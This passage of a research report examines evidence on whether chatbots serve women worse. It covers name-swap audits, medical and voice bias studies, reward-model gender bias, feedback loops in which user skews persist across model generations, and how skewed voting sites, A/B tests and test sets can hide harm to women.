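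Women also disagreed a great deal with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, was 0.38 for women's toxicity ratings and 0.38 for men's. A rater's gender therefore only weakly predicts how that person will judge an answer. The researchers did not ask women to compare the finished models, so it is unknown whether women would have preferred the ones trained on women's ratings.

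## Do chatbots now serve women less well, and is user data the cause?

When researchers send a chatbot the same request under a woman's name and under a man's, the answers are usually about equally good. In one set of medical tests, women got worse advice than men. Some voice models also describe speakers in stereotyped terms based on whether the voice is a woman's or a man's. Other differences favour women. Nobody has shown that a shortage of women in user data caused any of these differences.

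First-person fairness means that a chatbot treats its users equally. A chatbot fails at this if it writes a weaker cover letter for Mary than for John when both sent the same request. Third-person fairness concerns people outside the chat, such as when a chatbot helps an employer unfairly rank Mary's application below John's. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that a model could pass every test of third-person fairness and still give women vaguer career advice or less technical tutoring.

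### OpenAI's test with swapped names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested six OpenAI models on 1.1 million English prompts. Each prompt was the first message of a chat that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber had started between late 2023 and early January 2024. They had the models answer the same prompt for users with different first names. The main gender comparison used 30 names from US Social Security records. They gave the model the name through either the user's custom instructions ("My name is Ashley") or ChatGPT's memory feature. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

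A second model, GPT-4o, compared the answers so that people did not have to read private chats. It rated them on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. The researchers reported these ratings for GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, and found no significant difference in quality between the answers for women's names and those for men's names.

The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes. They gave GPT-4o pairs of answers, without indicating which name had received which, and had it judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Chatbots vary their answers at random, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs in which the stereotype was reversed.

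The differences can be erratic. In one request for 5 "ECE" projects, ChatGPT could read the letters as education or as engineering, and the user's name affected which it chose. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the effect of the name disappeared.

Harmful stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of random chats for every model. They were most common in story-writing, where the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, was above 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o about which pairs were stereotyped, with a correlation of 0.86.

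Finally, the researchers had GPT-4o look for differences in style across 100,000 random prompts. The table shows how often it judged each answer to have more of a given feature. Ties count as half for each side, so 50% means no difference.

| Feature of the answer | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| More concise | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| Simplified details of how to do something | 51.2% | 48.8% |
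| Generic solutions | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Positive and encouraging | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| More specific examples | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Extra aspects or context | 48.6% | 51.4% |

No single user could notice differences this small. They may also be partly an artefact of using GPT-4o as the judge, because its ratings of which answer used simpler language correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.48). Still, most of the differences are towards slightly simpler and less detailed answers for women.

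### What swapping names cannot detect

Tests that send a chatbot the same request under different names can only show whether it treats Mary and John differently. A shortage of women's data would probably harm women in ways these tests miss. If a model had seen too few questions about menopause, it would answer them equally badly for Mary and John. If its reward model had learned mainly men's tastes, it would give both of them the answer that men prefer.

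OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that its chatbot did not give women much worse answers because of their names. It provides little evidence on whether having too few women among its users made the chatbot worse at doing what women want. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit, noting that their method misses differences in what groups write about and how they write.

A test of the underrepresentation claim would have to compare chatbots' answers to women's own requests with their answers to men's, and ask both groups how satisfied they were. But if women ask more about coursework and men ask more about programming, a difference in accuracy may only mean that one subject is harder. Researchers would need some outside standard of difficulty, such as how well human experts answer the same questions.

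### Newer tests of advice and knowledge

Several other tests have found little or no gender gap. Abeliuk and colleagues sent three models requests in Spanish for advice on nine subjects, using 20 Chilean first names to signal gender and a larger set of names and surnames to signal social class. Overall, the names had small and mostly non-significant effects. The clearest effects were of class, in advice about employment. GPT-4o mini gave more helpful answers to people with upper-class names, according to an AI judge, and used a more positive tone with them. An older Qwen model from Alibaba was more positive towards people with lower-class names, and a newer one showed no significant difference in tone.

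The same paper cites Sorokovikova and colleagues, who found bias in advice on salary negotiation but none on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study by Morehouse and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write cover letters for different users and found no significant difference in quality. A chatbot may therefore answer factual questions equally well whoever is asking but give different advice where there is no single right answer. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of career advice from GPT-4 and Llama, argues that tests should also cover tone and expressed confidence, because these can affect whether a user trusts and acts on the advice.

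Names are a crude signal of gender, and most people never tell a chatbot their name. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used people's own writing instead. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 each conversation from the PRISM dataset, whose participants had stated their gender, followed by the same set of questions. The models answered with yes, no or a salary figure.

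The results for women were mixed:

- Llama 3 recommended higher starting salaries to women than to men with the same qualifications. Across all the groups in the study, the largest average difference in salary was just over $400.
- Llama 3 was also more likely to give women legal answers that favoured their side of a dispute.
- Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, although gender had no bearing on who qualified.
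- Both gave women more politically liberal answers to factual questions.

In some of the fields, a user's gender or race made a statistically significant difference to the answers on more than half of the questions. But with thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose the questions that each model was least sure about, which makes changes more likely. They measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Each person's earlier conversation differed in topic as well as style, so the models may have been reacting partly to what women had talked about.

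### Medical advice

The strongest evidence that chatbots serve women worse comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They used 61 cancer cases with questions from patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on sex. They then altered the messages in nine ways that should not change the advice, such as swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the writing more hesitant or more colourful, or adding typos or blank space.

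A smaller model read each answer and recorded whether it told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or use another medical resource. Chatbots can change their advice even when they get the same message twice, so the researchers counted only changes beyond that variation. On average, the alterations changed the advice about managing at home in about 7% more cases. The models also wrongly told patients to manage at home about 4% more often.

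Women fared worse in several of these comparisons. After the researchers added blank space, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Under most of the alterations, the models were also more likely to wrongly advise women against seeing a clinician. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but women were more likely to be wrongly told to manage at home.

In another test with 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, other AI programs played the patients. The alterations lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Where accuracy already differed between women and men, the gap usually remained.

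These gaps could matter greatly to a patient, but their size is uncertain. The women and men in the records had different complaints, which may explain some of the gap. Clinicians' answers were available for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that irrelevant details change the advice, and they do not claim that a given detail will always make it better or worse.

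### Voice

A voice often reveals a speaker's gender even when the words do not. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that process sound directly. They assembled 1,370 recordings of women and men of similar ages and accents speaking the same words. Each model had to pick which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional".

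Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest bias by voice. Its log odds ratio for occupations was 0.63, where zero means no bias. At that ratio, if it picked the stereotypically male job for half of the women, it would pick it for about 65% of the men. When it read the same words as text, with a woman's or a man's name attached, the ratio was 0.23, and it would pick that job for about 56% of the men. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias by voice.

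When Holtermann and colleagues had Gemini write short profiles of two speakers, it used "authoritative" and "analytical" more for men and "engaging" and "collaborative" more for women. This difference might affect the career advice women get, but the study did not test that. The models were describing people in recordings of everyday speech rather than responding to users who wanted help.

Another audit, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), found that two voice models recognised speaking style more often in female voices than in male voices. The rates were 71.4% and 65.2% for OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, and 73.0% and 67.9% for Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. These results make it harder to argue that voice models are simply worse for women, although recognising speaking style doesn't show that a model gives good answers. Accent affected the accuracy of answers. Gpt-realtime-2 answered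 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for people with a General American accent and 88.1% for people with a Mandarin accent.

### What users believe

Many people believe that AI suits men better, but the evidence for this is limited. The women and men who said so in the Shorenstein Center's survey may have got the idea as much from the news as from using chatbots. In the center's sample of American articles about AI, headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, and reporters cited men as experts 4.3 times as often.

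Users also can't easily tell whether chatbots serve women less well, because a woman doesn't see the answers she would have got as a man. In the 25 interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, women, men and non-binary people gave similar accounts of how accurate ChatGPT was, although men trusted it more. Most participants said they could spot errors when they knew the subject, and some checked other sources when they didn't. But 25 people are too few to rule out a difference in accuracy, and people would miss many errors on unfamiliar subjects.

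### Other possible causes

Even when a chatbot does treat women differently, a shortage of women among its users is only one possible cause. It could also have learned stereotypes from web text, inferred the user's gender and changed its answers accordingly, or responded poorly to some writing styles.

The best evidence on web text comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who compared four finished models with earlier versions that had been trained on example answers but not yet with reinforcement learning. On 19 sets of prompts, chosen mostly because they had shown bias, harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in the earlier versions.

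For example, one user's entire message was "44:4". The early version of GPT-4o mini described this to Melissa as a ratio of adults to infants, and to Anthony as something to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model replied to both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

The stereotypes were therefore present before reinforcement learning, which seems to have removed most of them, perhaps with help from other measures taken at the same time. This is evidence against the idea that men's ratings caused them. User data could still have contributed, because developers can also use people's chats to prepare the example answers. The finding also does not show that reinforcement learning made the models meet women's needs, since most women may like an answer less even if it is free of stereotypes.

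There is also evidence that models act on guesses about gender. Gourabathina and colleagues removed the signs of gender from patients' messages and asked each model to guess it. The models' advice then differed between patients they guessed were women and those they guessed were men. In the voice study, models better at telling women from men also stereotyped them more, and changing the pitch of a recording changed how the models described the speaker. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports a more direct test on three open models, in which locating and altering the models' representation of a patient's gender changed predictions such as the patient's risk of depression.

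Models' guesses about a user's gender may matter less in ordinary typed chats. Abeliuk and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues in which models struggled to infer users' backgrounds from realistic conversations. Guessing also cannot fully explain unequal treatment, because a model must have learned to treat women and men differently.

A chatbot could even learn from women's own data to give women simpler answers. Suppose women had more often given a thumbs-up to simpler answers, and their names were visible during training. The chatbot might then learn to give simpler answers to anyone with a woman's name. More data from women would strengthen this tendency, so a developer who responded to the gap by collecting more could make it worse. This case is hypothetical, but it shows why unequal treatment is not good evidence of underrepresentation.

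Writing style is a third possibility. In the medical tests, colourful language changed the advice about managing at home in about 13% more cases, the largest effect of any alteration. It also led the models to wrongly advise about 6% more patients to stay at home. Hesitant language had smaller effects, about 10% and 2%. Gourabathina and colleagues chose these styles partly because earlier research had linked them to women's writing. Men who write this way would presumably get the same bad advice, but women would get it more often if more of them write this way.

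A shortage of women's chats could contribute to this problem, since a model may respond worse to a style that is rare in its training data. But capital letters and stray spaces, which have little to do with gender, also changed the advice, so the models may simply have been sensitive to superficial changes in how a message is written.

### Reward models do not all lean the same way

If men's ratings had skewed training in a consistent direction, one might expect reward models to share that skew. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 16 publicly available reward models for gender bias. Their tests concern people mentioned in sentences rather than users, so they are relevant only to whether user data is the cause.

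The first test, WinoGender, uses pairs of sentences about people at work, with each pair differing only in the pronoun. Six of the 16 models tended to score the male version higher, four tended to score the female version higher, and six showed no clear preference. Of the five models the researchers examined closely, Skywork-8B preferred the male version in about 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B preferred the female version in about 65%.

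Ghazaryan and Dönmez argue that if the models had learned a gender preference from the data they share, they would all prefer the same gender. They conclude that the preference comes largely from chance in each training run. The argument is reasonable but rests mainly on five models, three of which are built on Llama. The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to complete the text, Skywork's preference for the male version fell from 73% to about 61%.

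Their second test, StereoSet, gave different results. It offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to continue a short text. Of the 16 models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred the opposite. ArmoRM-8B, which had almost no bias on WinoGender, chose the stereotype in about two thirds of the gender pairs, the highest share of the five. Most models avoided religious stereotypes, and the highest-ranked ones avoided racial stereotypes too. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and jobs. That would be a shared effect of the data, or at least a shared gap in them, which fits poorly with their conclusion from WinoGender.

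Neither test provides much evidence about the effects of women's underrepresentation. Raters who are mostly men would not necessarily prefer sentences with "he" in them, and women can favour stereotypes too. The researchers also did not compare models by how many women had supplied the preferences.

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data but started from different language models. The reward models then scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about love and relationships.

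More preference data narrowed this difference. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and that many did not close the gap between either model and Qwen. Pre-training can therefore shape reward models as well as chatbots. But the ratings also had an effect, so this work does not rule out user data as a cause. Christian and colleagues write that the effect of the training data's composition "remains underexplored".

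### The experiment that would settle it

The best way to find out would be to train the same chatbot several times, changing only how much of the user data came from women. A developer could do it in four steps:

1. Collect chats and ratings from users whose gender is known, and set some aside for testing.
2. Build training sets of equal size in which women supply, say, 22%, 40% and 50% of the data.
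3. Train several copies of the same starting model on each set, since two copies can differ by chance.
4. Have women and men judge the answers to the requests set aside, without knowing which model wrote them, and have experts check the facts.

If too little data from women is the problem, the models trained on more of it should make fewer mistakes on women's requests, or women should like their answers better. If neither happens, any gap has another cause. The developer could also rebalance the requests and the ratings separately. Improvement from rebalancing only the requests would suggest that the model had lacked examples of women's requests, while improvement from rebalancing only the ratings would suggest that it had learned men's preferences.

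The test would need to be fairly large. If women preferred the balanced model's answers 52% of the time, the developer would need about 4,900 independent comparisons by women to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If the rate were 55%, fewer than 800 would be enough. A company that already runs A/B tests on its users could easily collect either number.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Ali and colleagues came closest by training models only on women's ratings or only on men's, but they did not vary the mix or use data from a chatbot's ordinary users. Christian and colleagues varied the source and amount of preference data but not the raters' gender. Outsiders could run a small version with PRISM or Community Alignment, which record participants' gender, but only the companies could run it on the data they use.

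An easier check would be to compare existing chatbots. If user data matters a great deal, Claude and Grok, whose American users are mostly men, should serve women less well relative to men than ChatGPT does. ChatGPT should also have improved for women as their share of its users grew between early 2024 and mid-2025. But these chatbots also differ in their pre-training, paid raters and written rules, and OpenAI changed much else about ChatGPT over the same period. A difference in the expected direction would therefore be a reason to run the full experiment but could not replace it.

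## Can the gap reinforce itself from one model to the next?

The gap can in principle reinforce itself, but ChatGPT's history suggests that the effect is weak for the most popular chatbots. The cycle that Otis and colleagues predicted takes hold only if poor answers cause more women to leave than other factors bring in. Training data can also stay skewed after the mix of users changes, if developers keep training on old chats or on text that older models wrote.

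### When worse answers drive users away

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out the mathematics of a service that repeatedly retrains on its users' data. For each group of users,

users next round = users now × retention + new arrivals.

Retention is the fraction of a group's current users who stay, and it falls as the model makes more errors for that group. The number of new arrivals is constant. After each round, the developer trains a new model to minimize average error across current users, so a group that has shrunk has less influence on the next model.

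If retention stays the same for long enough, a group settles at the size where arrivals exactly replace the people who leave:

arrivals / (1 − retention).

Suppose 100 women and 100 men start using a chatbot each month, and 86% of female users and 90% of male users stay from one month to the next. The user base settles at 100/0.14, or 714, women and 100/0.10, or 1,000, men, so women are 42% of users. The developer then trains a new model on these users' chats. If women's smaller share makes the model worse for them and lowers their retention to 84%, their number settles at 100/0.16, or 625, and their share of users falls to 38%.

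Women's share fell by eight points at first and by three after the new model, so the gap kept growing, but more slowly. If each lost point of share keeps reducing women's retention by the same amount, their share will settle at about 37%. The second fall would be as large as the first only if the new model cut women's retention to 80%. The table compares the two cases.

| Stage | Women's share if retention first falls to 84% | Women's share if retention first falls to 80% |
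|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 42% | 42% |
| After one new model | 38% | 33% |
| After two | 37% | 28% |
| After three | 37% | 25% |
| Eventually | 37% | 23% |

A small loss therefore keeps growing only if each percentage point of share women lose lowers their retention enough to lose them at least one more point. Even then, 100 new women would arrive every month, so if every woman left after a month, there would still be 100 women for every 1,000 men. The example keeps men's retention at 90%, and the gap would grow somewhat more if each new model also suited men better.

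Hashimoto and colleagues also asked whether a gap can appear in a service that starts out balanced. They call the balance stable if a small chance gap shrinks, and unstable if it grows. In one of their examples, the model must give everyone the same number, but one group wants 1 and the other wants −1. A user's error is the square of the distance between the number they want and the number they get, and the fraction of users who stay is exp(−error). When the groups are equal, the best number is 0. If one group becomes slightly larger, the number moves towards what that group wants, and more of the other group leave. With these formulas, a small gap grows by about 10% a round, until the number suits only one group.

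This balance is unstable partly because users leave only over errors. If one user in ten also left each round for unrelated reasons, a small gap would slowly shrink instead. But if the error is the distance between the answer and what the user wants, rather than the square of that distance, the best answer is whatever the larger group wants, and no retention formula can make the balance stable. A chatbot that always gives the more popular answer, even when the margin is slight, could behave similarly when women and men want opposite answers.

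In one simulation, a program sorted data from two groups into two classes. The groups started out equal in size, and the program was about equally accurate for both. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from one of the groups.

They then tested whether people would want to leave a service that handled their language badly. They trained autocomplete programs on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%. A thousand people recruited online each retyped ten tweets, in either African-American or Standard American English, and said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the program. Among those who typed African-American English, median satisfaction was 3.7 out of 5 under ordinary training, and 70% would have stayed. With a training method that gives more weight to examples the program handles badly, median satisfaction was 4.0, and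 85% would have stayed.

That is a large change in retention for a small change in satisfaction, which the cycle requires. But the retention results are based on intentions stated after a short paid task, and the participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed. The researchers simulated the later rounds from the survey answers, so nobody actually left and no model was trained on data from the people who remained.

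People may also stay for reasons other than accuracy. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) uses a similar model. Users of a speaker-verification system stay if it recognises them, and loan applicants stay if they get the loan. Chatbot users may stay for flattery or company, so a chatbot could keep its female users even if it gives them poor information.

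### Skews that outlast the users

Old chats can preserve a skew even if no users leave. Suppose a developer has stored a million chats, 37% from women, and women now send 52% of new ones. After another million chats, women's share of the total is 44.5%, and after three million new chats it is about 48%. A fast-growing service will soon dilute its early data unless it reuses the old chats more than the new ones. But a public collection from 2023 will keep whatever skew it started with.

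Text and labels from older models can make a skew worse. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, repeatedly retrained an image model on a growing set of photographs. People labelled some of the new photographs, and the latest model labelled the rest. For activities such as cooking, where people had labelled between 60% and 80% of the subjects as female (about 70% overall), the first model applied that label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the rate was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new photographs and 95% when it labelled half. The skew towards men also grew in activities with more men.

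The gap can grow from one model to the next because a model that is unsure usually picks the more likely label. If two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of ambiguous photographs are nurses, it will label all of them nurses, and the next model will learn from those labels. A model that instead chose "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would preserve the original proportions.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on the total increase in bias. If people label *m* of the new examples in each round and the model labels *k*, the bias can never exceed that of the original human data by more than

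δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*,

where δ is the most bias that a single round of training can add. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and if they label a fifth, it is 5δ. The proof assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset does. It also assumes that people keep supplying the same kinds of photographs, so it does not cover users who leave.

In a test where GPT-2, an old language model, picked its words by sampling, the share of toxic text was the same after 13 rounds as at the start. Chatbots usually sample too. But reinforcement learning can make a chatbot give the most popular answer nearly every time, and sampling would not then restore the variety in people's original preferences.

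In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested a harsher case, in which each image generator learned only from the previous one's pictures. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, one gender disappeared from the generated faces within ten generations. But the pictures were already useless for training other models by the fifth generation, so a developer would probably have noticed the problem. With another collection, FairFace, the images deteriorated but the balance between groups remained. Real data greatly slowed the decline.

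Bias can grow before a model's general performance clearly declines. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small language model complete professional biographies, trained it on the results, and repeated this for five rounds. They measured the gap in how well the model recognised the professions of women and men. The gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while the model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed. By the fifth round the gap was 19.4, but the test score had also fallen from 42% to 32%. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then returned almost to its starting point.

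These three studies concern how models describe or label people, and none began with a shortage of female users. The same process could preserve tastes that a chatbot learned mainly from men, even after women became half of the users, if a developer used its answers to train the next chatbot or had it judge the next one's answers. But developers also collect new chats and ratings from people, which should limit the effect, as real data did in these experiments.

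### Why women caught up on ChatGPT

ChatGPT's early users were overwhelmingly male, and OpenAI could train on their chats. Yet women had caught up by July 2025, according to OpenAI's figures, and were still in the majority in June 2026. If worse answers for women had been the main influence on who used ChatGPT, women's share should have stayed low or fallen.

The most likely reason is that many more women started using ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Axios that the key was expanding use beyond early adopters. In the retention model, if 84% of women and 90% of men stayed each month, women would still become half of the users with 160 women arriving for every 100 men. Women's catching up therefore shows that any self-reinforcing cycle was weaker than the forces that spread the chatbot to the general public, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT served women as well as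 it served men.

ChatGPT was probably also improving for both sexes. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, whether women stay depends on how well the service works for them, even if it works better for men. OpenAI used software to judge from users' next messages whether they were satisfied, and found about three good interactions for every bad one in late 2024 and more than four by July 2025. These figures combine women and men, but if ChatGPT improved for women too, they had more reason to stay, even if it improved more for men.

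ChatGPT's history is weaker evidence about the most advanced and specialised products, which haven't reached such a broad public. Their new users may still come mostly from fields with many men, so fewer women would join to replace those who leave. Their datasets are also smaller, and a woman who dislikes one of these products can easily switch to ChatGPT. Ethier reports that the gap in time spent on AI tools is still widening for frontier products. OpenAI's figures leave out its coding agent, Codex, so they can't show whether women are catching up there.

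A persistent gap does not prove a cycle, however. Women's share of Claude's users seems to have stayed near 31%, but until 2025 Anthropic trained only on chats from people who had explicitly agreed to this. A shortage of women's chats in its training data is therefore unlikely to have caused most of that gap.

### Do poor answers drive women away?

No published study seems to have examined whether women leave chatbots because of poor answers more often than men do. The companies could easily check this. OpenAI reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. But OpenAI doesn't split this figure by gender, and it excludes people who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account.

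Meta's study of heart reactions gives a rough idea of how much satisfaction matters to retention. It linked hearting more answers to 8% higher odds of staying, which would raise a retention rate of 86% to about 87%. In the worked example, by contrast, women's retention had to fall by six points for the second loss of share to match the first. Hearts are a poor measure of quality, though, and people who were already likely to stay may leave more of them.

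Women's lower persistence with AI tools may be the closest thing to direct evidence that the gap reinforces itself. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley found women less familiar with these tools and less persistent when using them. Women might give up sooner because they get worse answers than men. They might also get equally bad answers but give up sooner because they have had less practice or expect less from the tool. The results of the tests with swapped names fit the second explanation better, but they can't rule out the first.

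There is better evidence that women use chatbots less for reasons unrelated to the answers they get. In a Danish survey published in 2024, women were about 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to use ChatGPT. Many workers who believed it would save them time still did not plan to use it in the next two weeks. According to SHRM's *How to address the AI adoption gender gap*, an interview with one of the economists behind the survey, the biggest barrier was lack of training.

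Women may also be judged more harshly than men for using AI at work. Lean In, which campaigns for women in the workplace, describes a study of engineers who used AI to help write code. Women were twice as likely as men to lose some of their reputation for competence, although the code was the same. Many women also object to the technology itself. Peck (2026), in *Women don't like AI. They have reasons*, reports on an October 2026 survey in which women were far more negative about AI than men.

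Poor answers might still be one reason for the 8% gap that the German study could not explain, and bad experiences with chatbots could also have shaped some of the attitudes it controlled for. But an employer's lack of support or a woman's own principles do not become stronger reasons to leave each time a new model learns from fewer women, so they can keep women's share low for years without making it fall further.

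## How does the same skew distort the testing of new models?

The people who use chatbots most also have the most influence on which new models look good. If most of them are men, a developer could train a model mainly on men's data, test it mainly on men, and conclude that it had improved when it had become worse for women. Nobody knows how often this happens, because most tests don't record users' gender.

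Users judge new models on public voting sites, in live tests inside a product, and through test sets that developers build from their past chats. In all three, a daily chatbot user usually counts for more than a monthly one.

### Voting sites

The best-known voting site is LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The visitor votes for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers. The votes determine a public ranking of models. LMArena tells visitors that their preferences have already changed how companies train models and which ones they release.

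Visitors can vote as often as they like. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of 2.7 each. But LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports a session with 118 votes. When LMArena calculates what people ask about, it uses only the first vote in each session on the redesigned site so that long sessions don't dominate, but its ranking counts every vote.

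Women's share of these votes is unknown. In 2023 anyone could vote without registering, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and LMArena lists no fields about the voter for its 2025 dataset. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) describes the visitors as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters. The French government's voting site also attracts people already interested in AI, and *compar:IA* warns that they may type short prompts to test a model rather than to get something done. Men are probably the majority on such sites, but this is a guess.

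LMArena's visitors also ask more about coding and maths than ChatGPT's users do. These topics made up about 17% of English comparisons in Caoui's data for April to July 2025, whereas they had fallen to 5.1% of ChatGPT conversations. Caoui found that people with coding or maths questions preferred answers from models that do well on coding tests. For writing, casual conversation and finding information, models with higher coding scores tended to give slightly less popular answers. Too many coding requests could therefore raise the ranking of models that suit most women less well, even if women and men agreed about every answer. The same would be true for men who don't write code.

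LMArena says that the more people vote, the more "reliable and representative" its ranking becomes. More votes do make it more reliable, because random error shrinks, but they make it more representative only if they come from a different mix of people. As with pooled ratings in training, how far the shortage of women shifts the ranking depends on their share of the votes and how much women and men disagree, not on the number of votes.

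Researchers can check for this kind of problem across languages because they can see which language a prompt is in. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided LMArena's votes into four groups by language. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average, but it did noticeably worse in some languages. The same check for women would require knowing which votes came from women.

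### Live tests

In a live test, or A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new model. This makes the comparison fair, because both models get a similar mix of users, but it doesn't correct the underrepresentation of women in that mix.

The result also depends on what the developer counts. Meta counted hearts per million answers in its test of heart-trained chatbots, so a person who received 100 answers had 100 times the weight of a person who received one. If a developer instead measures the fraction of users who come back the next week, each user counts once. Neither measure includes people who left earlier because of poor answers.

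The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 60% of men and 30% of women prefer answer A to answer B. It uses the rough estimates that women make up 31% of American Claude users and account for 22% of the activity.

| What the test counts | Women's weight | Overall preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Every message equally | 22% | 53% |
| Every user equally | 31% | 51% |
| Women and men equally | 50% | 45% |

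The developer would choose A in the first two cases and B in the third. Counting users rather than messages reduces the skew, but not enough to change the decision here. The problem should be much smaller for ChatGPT, since women send about half of the messages.

A developer can also apply users' preferences before a live test, as Meta did when it screened new models with a model of user feedback. Any skew in the feedback then carries over to the screening.

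### Test sets

A developer can test each new chatbot on prompts saved from past chats and have people or another model judge the answers. If the developer picks the prompts at random, a person who wrote 50 times as many prompts as someone else will, on average, have 50 times as many in the test.

Rare topics can be missing from a test set entirely. Suppose that one in 500 of women's messages is about menopause and that men never ask about it. If women send half of all messages, a random test set of 1,000 prompts will contain one such question on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If women send 22%, that chance rises to 64%.

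Some test sets come from the same place as training data. ArenaHard is a set of prompts from Chatbot Arena, which also passes data to companies whose models appear on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. In its experiments, access to more of this data raised ArenaHard scores by up to 112% in relative terms. The researchers treat this as overfitting, meaning that a model has learned the peculiarities of a test. If so, a company could get a much better score by fitting its model to what Arena's visitors ask and like, without improving it as much for anyone else.

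Many standard tests consist of questions with known answers, and their makers rarely describe who wrote or checked the questions. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reviewed the papers behind 30 popular tests, 29 of which involved human annotators. Of those 29 papers, 17 gave no demographic information about the annotators, and none of the 29 gave their gender, age or ethnicity.

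The test questions mention men more often than women. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", while 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the annotators' gender was related to this imbalance, because the papers didn't report their gender.

These counts are weak evidence that the tests misjudge how well a model serves women. A model that can work out what a man is doing with a chisel can presumably do the same for a woman. The subjects a test covers may matter more than the counts. DROP, a reading test, uses passages about history and American professional football, so a high score is little evidence that a model handles questions on childcare or contraception well. Annotators' tastes matter less when a question has one right answer.

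### Why a skewed test can miss the harm

If a test has the same skew as the training data, it can make a harmful change look like progress. Suppose a new model answers men's requests correctly two percentage points more often than the old one, and women's requests five points less often. If 22% of the test prompts come from women, the overall score changes by

0.78 × 2 − 0.22 × 5 = +0.46 points.

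The developer sees a small improvement. With equal numbers of prompts from women and men, the score would have fallen by 1.5 points.

The same thing happens with preferences. If women supplied 22% of the ratings in training, the chatbot would learn to give answer A, and most of the same users would like that answer in a live test. To see the harm, the developer would need to look at women's and men's ratings separately or test the chatbot on a different mix of people.

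### How much could gender change a ranking?

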